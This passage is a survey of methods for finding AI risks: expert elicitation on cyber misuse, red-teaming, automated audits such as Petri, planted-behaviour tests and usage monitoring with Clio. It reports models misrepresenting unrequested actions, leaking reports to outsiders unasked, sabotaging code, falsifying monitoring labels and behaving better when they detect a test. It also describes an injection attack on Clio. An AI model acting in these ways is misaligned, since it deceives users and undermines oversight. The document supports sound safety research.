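The choice of which scenarios to model can make the gap bigger. SaferAI's types of attacker, target and attack could give about 560 combinations, and it modelled nine. It favoured attacks that have been common and dropped those that looked unrealistic. Murray and colleagues admit that this favours familiar scenarios, but think it may be justified over the next 12 months because novel ones are probably a small part of the risk. That may well be true for cybercrime, but it is a judgement about scenarios they haven't modelled, and it would be much harder to defend over a longer period or for a less familiar kind of risk.

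Attacks that don't happen yet pose another technical problem. SaferAI usually starts from the level of risk without AI and asks how much AI would increase it. If no amateur hacker currently attacks uranium processing plants, the starting number is zero, and doubling it still gives zero. Someone has to estimate an absolute number instead, without a baseline to work from. For an attack that nobody has thought of, SaferAI's researchers say a different approach would be necessary.

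### Getting the numbers from experts

There is little data on most of these quantities, so analysts ask experts. The classic procedure is the Delphi method. A facilitator collects anonymous estimates, sends the group a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and lets everyone revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The estimates are anonymous to prevent a senior or forceful person from swaying the others.

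SaferAI uses a modified version called the IDEA protocol, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the material and makes an estimate alone.
2. The experts look at one another's estimates and discuss them.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and testing people's reasoning.

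In the full version, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. For the phone call, an expert might say 10%, 40% and 20%, with 80% confidence. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. Organisers can also check for overconfidence with practice questions that have known answers. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 80% confidence, about 16 should contain the right answer. If only ten do, the expert needs to give wider ranges. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises and brought in superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, to question the experts' reasoning.

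Researchers can pool the experts' answers in several ways. SaferAI picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Each total therefore reflects one expert's view of the attack, and disagreement between experts widens the spread of the totals instead of being averaged out.

### Two groups, two answers

A small pilot shows how much the result can depend on which experts take part. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked specialists in cybersecurity and AI about a single step, in which a criminal group creates working malware. Without AI, the group had a 25% chance of success. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance with an AI that could solve that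 exercise but nothing harder. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two separate groups. For the fourth exercise, the published final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI this capable would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware development involves messy, connected problems, unlike the self-contained puzzles in hacking exercises. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported either about 58% or 33%, and the experts would have seemed to agree fairly well in both cases.

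Discussion corrects some mistakes. One expert began with 75% for the easiest exercise, far above everyone else, and came down to 30% after talking to the others. But discussion also pulls people towards their colleagues' estimates. In the more worried group, an expert who started at 40% on the fourth exercise moved to 55% after hearing from colleagues at 55% and 60%. Readers can't tell from the final numbers whether that expert learned something or just gave in.

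Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, is another known problem. Some participants in the pilot felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises got harder. In SaferAI's later work, reviewers received a risk model with the numbers already filled in, which could easily have anchored them. The researchers tested this on one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

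That result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and looked for wrong numbers. A more useful test for risk identification would be to delete a whole step or pathway and see whether the reviewer notices. SaferAI's researchers also suggest having several experts build their own risk models before comparing them. This would cost more but probably find more pathways, because nobody would start from someone else's list.

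Touzet and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent, much-discussed attack. They recommend diverse panels so that individual biases average out. Drawing all the experts from one field is a problem because averaging won't remove a bias they all share.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI applied the full method in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' (2025) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper's nine risk models cover attacks ranging from amateurs altering invoices to a state stealing missile designs. The researchers broke the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between machines.

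SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one of the risk models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in total, and the process can take up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight risk models, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

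The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities, possibly in part because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Some experts expressed more uncertainty, by giving wider ranges, when their estimates were far from the rest of the group's, while others hardly did so. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure they had been shown, apparently without noticing.

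The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these estimates together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Jackson and colleagues also object that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. The results for eight of the nine risk models therefore deserve much less weight than the result for the ransomware attack.

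With the AI systems of autumn 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by a state and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. The researchers also found a statistical cause. The no-AI estimates had long tails of uncertainty, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more even ranges. If an attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $20 million otherwise, the average is $2.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the $20 million case will report a fall in risk even if the actual risk is unchanged.

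No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more likely to work or more costly for the victim. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

The human experts' discussion of the ransomware attack produced the most useful results for identifying risks. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the ransomware business isn't technical. Criminals usually work as partners of an established gang, and one gang, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also take a threat more seriously if they recognise the gang's name. Launching many more attacks could attract attention, and the size of the ransom depends heavily on what the victim can afford and on company policy. AI may do little to change these factors, and a developer that treated cyberattacks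 as a matter of hacking skill would have no reason to consider them.

One participant also raised a nastier possibility while explaining why the ransom might be higher than the others expected. Attackers could use AI to design ransomware that targets healthcare and threatens to harm patients. Asking for a number therefore helped to bring out this threat, which a developer could put in its risk register as a separate threat model with its own victims and safeguards.

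Getting the victim to pay was one of the steps the panelists disagreed about most. They were cybersecurity experts, and many found it hard to say whether an AI that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Insurers and professional ransom negotiators would have been better people to ask.

### False precision or useful guesses

Critics of this kind of work think the numbers make it look more reliable than it is. At a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, participants doubted that more detailed risk models were worth building with such poor data, since extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Some of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so this isn't simply a dispute between people who build risk models and people who don't. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

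Multiplying the estimates compounds their errors. The voice fraud estimate has six inputs: the number of groups, the attempts per group, three probabilities and the damage. If an expert sets each input 50% too high, the estimated total will be more than 11 times the correct figure, because 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but an expert who is generally too worried about AI, or not worried enough, will tend to err in the same direction every time.

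The main argument for using numbers is that they can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if a developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, Murray and colleagues argue that someone can go back and find the bad estimate. Explicit numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. The two groups in the pilot could have agreed that AI gave criminals "some help" without discovering that they had opposite views of what hacking exercises measure.

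This argument is good for harms that happen often, like ransomware, although even there reported losses vary a lot between sources and attackers' tools change while researchers are collecting the data. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, a decade without one has a probability of about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so it would be almost no evidence about who was right.

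Researchers can test some of the individual steps instead. In an uplift study, they compare how well people do a task with and without AI. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for such studies before the results come in. Another option is to use broad probability bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, which at least avoids overstating what the assessors know.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the cyber study's exact numbers to make decisions for now, so the two sides disagree less about the totals than they first appear to. There is a better case for using the estimates to compare steps or to decide which uncertainty to investigate next, because two risk models can give very different totals even when the same safeguard would help most in both.

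A developer that mainly wants to identify risks can learn a lot from the method without trusting any of the totals. Before committing to a probability, the experts in the pilot kept asking how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had and how good they were at using AI. The written scenario didn't specify any of this, and the experts noticed the gaps because they had to give a number.

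## Open-ended red-teaming by people and by models

Red-teamers work with the model itself, whereas the experts who estimated the ransomware attack worked from a written scenario. They give the model unusual requests to see what goes wrong, often with a particular risk in mind. For example, a developer that tracks biological weapons might hire virologists and ask them to get the model's help with steps they know are difficult. This teaches the developer more about a risk it already tracks but doesn't add new risks to its list.

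Campos and colleagues define open-ended red-teaming as red-teaming that doesn't restrict testers to predefined risk categories. They want developers to use it to find risks that their earlier risk modelling missed.

The same person can report different things when testing for a specific risk and when red-teaming open-endedly. Suppose a virologist gets no help from a model with a dangerous pathogen, but notices that it makes up safety data for ordinary lab chemicals. In a test for weapons risk, the model passes. If the virologist had been asked to report anything surprising, the report would include the invented data, and the developer would have a new candidate hazard.

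### Setting up the exercise

Campos and colleagues want testers, both staff and outsiders, to have enough expertise to recognise a hazard and adequate time, resources and access to the model. They also want testers to have a method for exploring the model systematically, and suggest building on the system card for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. But they don't set numerical minimums for any of these requirements, so a developer could claim that a weekend of testing was adequate.

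Choosing the right experts is probably the hardest part of open-ended red-teaming. A developer that is worried about viruses knows to call a virologist, but it can't know which specialist would recognise a hazard that nobody has described. Testers tend to look for the kinds of problem they know, so the developer can recruit people from many fields. Testers' access also limits what they can find. Someone who only sees the finished chatbot can't discover what the same model does when it has a payment account and works unsupervised for a week.

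Under this scheme, developers do nearly all of their risk modelling before the final training run, but open-ended red-teaming needs a model to test. Testers are therefore looking for new risks while the company is preparing for release, when a serious finding is most disruptive. This is a good reason for the scheme's requirement that developers commit not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently.

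Many of the testers' reports will probably be minor or impossible to reproduce, so someone has to sort them. Campos and colleagues suggest doing this in stages. Reviewers might start with a quick method, such as a fishbone diagram of possible causes, and examine a problem more thoroughly as they confirm that it is significant. The most serious problems get a full risk model.

### From a strange result to a new threat model

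Campos and colleagues give long context, a model's ability to take in a very large amount of text at once, as an example of a development that a risk model could miss. A model with a long context can use knowledge it picks up while someone is using it, as well as what it learned in training. A developer might have assumed that only knowledge from training could let a model help with biological weapons.

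Suppose the developer had removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. A user could now paste those papers into the conversation and ask for help with them. The risk category is the same, but the old safeguard doesn't block this new route to harm, so the developer has to change its risk model and assess the risk again.

This is an illustration, and Campos and colleagues don't report that a red team discovered it. Engineers also know in advance that they are giving a model a longer context, though they could more easily overlook the effect on biological risk.

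Stelling and colleagues would give a framework credit for a pre-release process specifically for finding unknown risks. The process can look for new categories of risk or new routes to a familiar harm, so the long-context case would count. The framework should also describe the testers' time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why these are enough. Stelling and colleagues ask for the same information about outside testers, and weight the internal process at 70% and the external one at 30%.

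Under a separate criterion, when testers find a new risk, the developer should do more risk modelling and sometimes revise several existing risk models. For example, testers might see signs of instrumental reasoning, where an AI model seeks something like access or influence to help it reach another goal. That could affect the developer's estimates for sabotage, cyberattack and manipulation.

This last link is most often missing. Of the twelve developers, only NVIDIA got any credit for feeding the findings into its risk models, and it scored 10%. The others may do this without writing it down, but Meta's 75% score for how it would take in new risks discovered after release shows that such a process can be written down.

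Without this link, a developer can easily treat a finding as a bug and train the model to stop the strange behavior without asking who else the same tendency could hurt.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model as a "scientist" that invents tasks and another as the "subject" that attempts them. The two can be the same model. The method works like this:

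1. The scientist gets a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code for them, including instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It also checks how easily the subject copes and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and throws it away unless it is "interestingly new".
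4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success goes into the archive as a capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.
5. After thousands of rounds, software sorts the tasks into clusters. The scientist then writes a report on each cluster, picking out successes and failures that look surprising.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, producing 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers couldn't find online, but it got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. In another task, it reversed the words of a sentence and capitalised them as instructed, but didn't change "dog" to "cat".

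Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated marking agreed fairly well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86, but was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on tasks the reviewers rated very difficult, which is unfortunate because many dangerous abilities would presumably show up in difficult tasks.

The method finds abilities and failures that nobody asked about, and about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. To turn a finding into a threat model, someone still has to work out how it could lead to harm, such as how a model that "fails to follow three instructions in a row" could get a person hurt. The experiments also used single questions and answers in text, so they couldn't have caught an agent splitting an $18,000 bill to avoid asking for approval.

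Lu and colleagues recommend using the method in addition to existing safety tests, and still advise that people review the results. They used models from 2024 and expect stronger ones to be better scientists.

### How Petri works

Petri is a tool for finding bad behaviour, whereas Automated Capability Discovery mostly maps what a model can and can't do. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to an independent nonprofit and released version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

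According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, each audit starts with a "seed", a short description of a situation to try. One built-in seed is about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. An auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's background instructions and simulates any tools it needs. It then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. Researchers can read the worst transcripts themselves.

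Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds and two auditor models, which gave 362 conversations for each model tested. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every conversation. A full run with the current default seeds typically takes a few hours, so a developer can easily repeat it for each new model.

Anthropic also runs a larger audit of its own. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. With that many sessions, a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 would have only about a one-in-five chance of turning up.

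Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that automated scores from Bloom, a related tool, correlate strongly with labels they assigned by hand. But researchers specify which behaviour Bloom should measure, and judging a specified behaviour is easier than judging an unexpected one. Petri 3.0 links the two tools, so researchers can use Petri to find a strange behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it happens and how bad it is.

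### What the audits turned up

In Petri 2.0, xAI's model Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users. When the researchers read the transcripts, they saw that Grok 4 would do something nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when the user asked about it. The judges scored unrequested actions and deception separately, but people had to read the conversations to see that the two went together.

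Whistleblowing is a better example of behaviour outside the usual categories. Anthropic first described it in its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. In simulated companies, a model with broad access and permission to act independently would sometimes report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without asking anyone. In Anthropic's tests with Petri, models from other developers did this too. Some models even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

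Anthropic then tested seven models, changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Models were less likely to report the company if they had less freedom to act, if its leaders weren't involved, or if the wrongdoing was harmless. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original scenario, at about 0.8 on the judge's scale. GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 0.25, and its score fell below 0.05 when the instructions didn't give it freedom to act.

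These results give a developer most of what it needs for a threat model. In one possible scenario, a company gives an agent access to its email and files and tells it to use its own initiative. The agent misreads a document, decides that the managers are covering something up, and sends confidential records to a regulator. This leaks private information and may put an innocent employee under investigation. The experiments show which conditions make this more likely, and they suggest limiting the agent's freedom as a safeguard.

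None of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways describes this kind of harm, probably because a single mistaken report falls far short of a catastrophe. Screening it out could be sensible, but it also means that a developer can discover a hazard and study it carefully without its framework covering it.

Whistleblowing by models has since appeared in a different form. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures in models from several developers: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels for AI monitoring, and coaching whistleblowers. A developer that had treated whistleblowing as a bug and trained its model to stop sending reports could easily miss the model coaching a person to send them.

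### Testing auditors on planted behaviours

Researchers can check an auditing agent by hiding something in a model and seeing whether the agent finds it. Anthropic did this with a forerunner of Petri that held hundreds of conversations in parallel. In July 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reported that the agent had identified seven of ten planted quirks. It struggled with quirks that were subtle, such as self-promotion, or hard to trigger.

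One of the target models had a planted tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's account of the work, notes that the auditor became more enthusiastic too. This is a problem for a search because an auditor that picks up the target's behaviour may stop recognising it as strange.

*AuditBench* (2026) gives researchers a larger set of models for this kind of test. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from frequent flattery to geopolitical loyalties that only show up in certain contexts.

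In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind test with five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. But the test was a basic check, because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide what they were doing.

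All of these tests use behaviours that a researcher thought of and planted. An agent that finds seven out of ten of them may be much worse at finding behaviours that nobody has imagined, particularly if the judge has no score for them.

### Shared blind spots

In the main Automated Capability Discovery experiment, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, attempted them and marked many of the answers. If it had learned something false about a subject, it could write a bad task, give a wrong answer and mark that answer as correct. If it had learned nothing about a subject, it might never write a task on it.

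Lu and colleagues address this by using several different models as the scientist. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. These covered many of the same subjects but also included stranger ones, such as a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. One task was to make a code from the names of colours, but GPT-4o used animals instead. The results show that the choice of scientist affects what the search finds, though a larger number of odd tasks doesn't necessarily include more hazards.

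Petri 2.0 uses two auditor models and three judge models for a similar reason. This should help catch problems that one company's models miss, but it helps less with problems that all the models miss. There could be many of those, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Anthropic acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests.

A judge could also score models like itself too leniently. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models give transcripts better scores when they believe Claude wrote them. The effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for the older Haiku 4.5. Favouritism therefore looks like a small problem in the newer judges, though even a fair judge can fail to recognise a new kind of harm.

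Human testers share blind spots too, just as expert panels do, so using people and models together seems better than relying on either.

### Deciding what counts as bad

An automated judge has to be told what to look for. Petri's dimensions include sycophancy and deception because people already worry about them. If a model did something harmful that none of the dimensions described, the transcript could get a low score and nobody would read it.

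Petri partly deals with this through a general dimension for anything "concretely concerning or dangerous", which a model can apply to cases Petri's designers never considered by using ordinary ideas of harm. Researchers can also read some transcripts with low scores. At least one of Anthropic's system cards has a section for other concerning or surprising behaviour, where the company can report findings that don't fit its usual headings.

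Automated Capability Discovery avoids the problem by recording successes and failures instead of good and bad behaviour. But it records a dangerous ability as just another success, so a person has to spot it in the report.

The scenarios also depend on what people think might go wrong. Anthropic says that most of the time its researchers spend on seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. They draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and they include behaviours that may only matter for more capable models. A seed can lead to unexpected findings, as the whistleblowing results show, but the auditor is unlikely to explore situations far from every seed.

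Newer methods automate some of this work. In "abstractive red-teaming", which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed in March 2026, researchers search for categories of user requests that reliably make a model behave out of character. They don't have to think of each request in advance, but they still need a description of how the model should behave.

### When a model notices the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. An audit that found no problems would then misrepresent how the model behaves with real users. This affects all behavioural testing, but it is especially hard to handle in an open-ended search, where nobody knows what the missing behaviour would have looked like.

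Developers usually respond by making tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that prompts the auditor to redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models wrote that they were being tested. Anthropic hasn't shown how much the changes reduced unstated awareness of being tested.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. When a model compared an audit with real use, it then mistook the audit for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The audited models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, which is some evidence that the earlier results weren't badly distorted, at least for that behaviour.

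Realism can also make a search worse. After Anthropic's changes, several models took fewer unrequested actions. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models missed them. Testing on live systems would be even more realistic, but test agents have already broken into real organisations.

### An open search can turn into a list

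Developers also use these audits to compare one model with the next. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, and later reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. Developers need to give every model the same scenarios to compare them fairly, but they also need to keep changing the scenarios to find new hazards.

A developer that only reruns its old scenarios is again testing against a list, even if the list has more than a thousand entries. The developer can keep a fixed set for comparisons and write new scenarios for each release. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, including some about AI systems colluding with each other, a risk that few of the documents in MIT's catalogue discuss.

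## Learning from how models are used after release

Users try far more things with a model than a developer can write tests for, so their conversations are an obvious place to look for hazards that testers missed. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their families and their employers' secrets, and they send millions of messages a day, so a developer needs a way to learn how people use the model without reading most of what they write.

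Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built for this. It uses Claude models for much of the work:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. It can also record other features, such as the language.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description.
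4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information.
5. The system sorts the remaining groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts then browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by, for example, how often Claude refused a request, and look more closely at any group that stands out. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

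To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. Clio put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify common uses, but the test didn't measure whether it would detect a few unusual conversations among a million ordinary ones.

### What Clio found

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million real conversations, at just over 10%. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement accompanying the paper, also lists less expected uses, including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and hints for crossword puzzles.

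Clio also found abuse that was not visible in single conversations. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. This is harmless from one user, but the accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated spam operation. Another set of accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and a third set was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic banned all of these accounts after staff investigated. For safety work like this, Anthropic keeps the small groups and can trace results back to accounts, but only a few authorised employees can see those results.

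Anthropic also compared Clio's results with those of its automated misuse detectors. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the detectors often missed translations of explicit material, and they wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can find "unknown unknowns". Anthropic used it to look for them after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US election. But Tamkin and colleagues don't name any new kind of harm from either search. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. Spam, explicit content and resold accounts were also familiar problems. The published results are therefore better evidence that Clio finds new cases of known harms than that it finds new kinds of harm,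 although Anthropic may have found things it didn't publish.

### Newer systems, and the price of privacy

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Earlier that year, it had let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use the system to design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Previous research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. A developer that relied on the older research would underestimate the harm a wrong answer could do, for example on a legal problem.

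The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers can't read the conversations to check the results. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

OpenAI regularly publishes usage statistics, called OpenAI Signals, partly to inform policymakers. These cover trends such as work-related use, so they are probably less helpful for finding hazards. *Urania* (2025) introduced a Google system that is more like Clio. It uses differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can affect the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Google was using the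 system to study what people ask its image generator to do.

Clio has no such guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and sends the chatbot many fake chats that resemble that person's. Clio groups the fakes with the real chat, and instructions hidden in the fakes get the summarising model to reveal the person's illness. The attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases and almost never produced a wrong diagnosis.

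The researchers, one of whom works at Google, tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, so they didn't expose any real patients. Anthropic accepted that such attacks are a risk. It also commissioned an outside audit, in which the auditors couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations.

Stronger privacy protections make rare hazards harder to find. If no single conversation can noticeably change the results, they can't reveal a hazard that appears in only one conversation.

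### Threat intelligence reports

Threat intelligence teams investigate particular accounts in much more detail. They work out who is behind an account, what else that person is doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detectors. OpenAI publishes similar findings. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes an OpenAI report on romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

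Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven areas of harm. One of them is illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects a model's answers on a huge scale to train its own model. The seven areas overlap surprisingly little with the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy:

| Harm area in the September report | Counterpart in the policy (version 3.4) |
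|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Both thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| Conventional weapons | Partial: the automated research threshold mentions weapons development, but its evaluations focus on AI research |
| Cyber operations | **None** |
| Influence operations | **None** |
| Surveillance | **None** |
| Scams and fraud | **None** |
| Illicit distillation | **None** |

Anthropic does act on the five areas that have no counterpart in its policy, by banning accounts and improving its safeguards. They are therefore missing from the policy because of how Anthropic screens risks for inclusion. Surveillance and fraud, like cyberattack, may not be severe enough to qualify.

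Distillation is harder to leave out on those grounds. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the collected answers contain little about either subject, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. Distillation could therefore lead to a risk that Anthropic does track. The company attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a single campaign by Alibaba. In 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from one of its security standards because the models that standard covered weren't yet dangerous enough for it to matter.

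The September report has no separate harm areas for two of the policy's thresholds, misaligned AI and automated research. This is unsurprising, since the report is about people misusing Claude.

Conventional weapons are the best example of usage leading to a new category. Anthropic describes six cases it has investigated over the past year, including a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. Anthropic has since developed tests of how well models can help with conventional weapons, and has launched new detectors for work on weapons and powerful explosives. The category was new to Anthropic's threat reports, but its usage rules already named weapons development as a banned use.

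### Harms that usage data misses

A harm has to be fairly common to form its own group. If it appears in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million contains about ten examples. Clio would drop a group that small if the minimum group size were 50, the example Annamalai and colleagues give. Anthropic removes the minimum for safety work, but this helps only if the ten conversations form a group. They could easily end up in a larger group whose label doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

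The harm also has to be visible in the text. In April 2026, a company in China was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them within two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Anthropic says none of the exchanges showed the deception or how the company made money from it. A tool that grouped these conversations by topic would probably have labelled them as role-play. Anthropic often catches operations like this through signs of account abuse, such as the use of known reseller networks.

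For some uses, the developer has no text to review. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't stop or observe the platform. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its trained parameters, can also use it without the developer seeing what they do.

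Many business customers also have agreements under which the developer deletes their data immediately. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a blocked request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its users' content, and its developer had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

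Developers are now trying to close this gap. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with its Claude Fable 5 model, and from June 2026 it applied the rule to organisations that had previously had no data retention. Many customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers to let them store the data themselves while the company's automated systems look for misuse across sessions. Customers can choose to have their own staff, rather than Anthropic's, review anything suspicious. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention.

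OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, which gives OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. This should help OpenAI catch a known type of misuse spread over many conversations. The system seems much less suited to finding a new type, because there wouldn't be a category for it yet and OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations to create one unless the customer shares them.

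### Do severe harms have small early versions?

Usage analysis can only find a harm once people are exposed to it, which is too late if the harm can't be undone. Its defenders can argue that smaller harms usually come before severe ones. Most criminals' early attempts fail or do limited damage, so a developer that watches closely can respond before anyone succeeds on a large scale.

How well this works depends on how often successful misuse is catastrophic. Suppose each successful misuse of a certain kind has a probability s of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least ten smaller successes occur before the first catastrophe is (1 − s)¹⁰. This is about 90% if s is 1%, but about 0.1% if s is 50%. Failed attempts can also provide a warning if the developer can see them.

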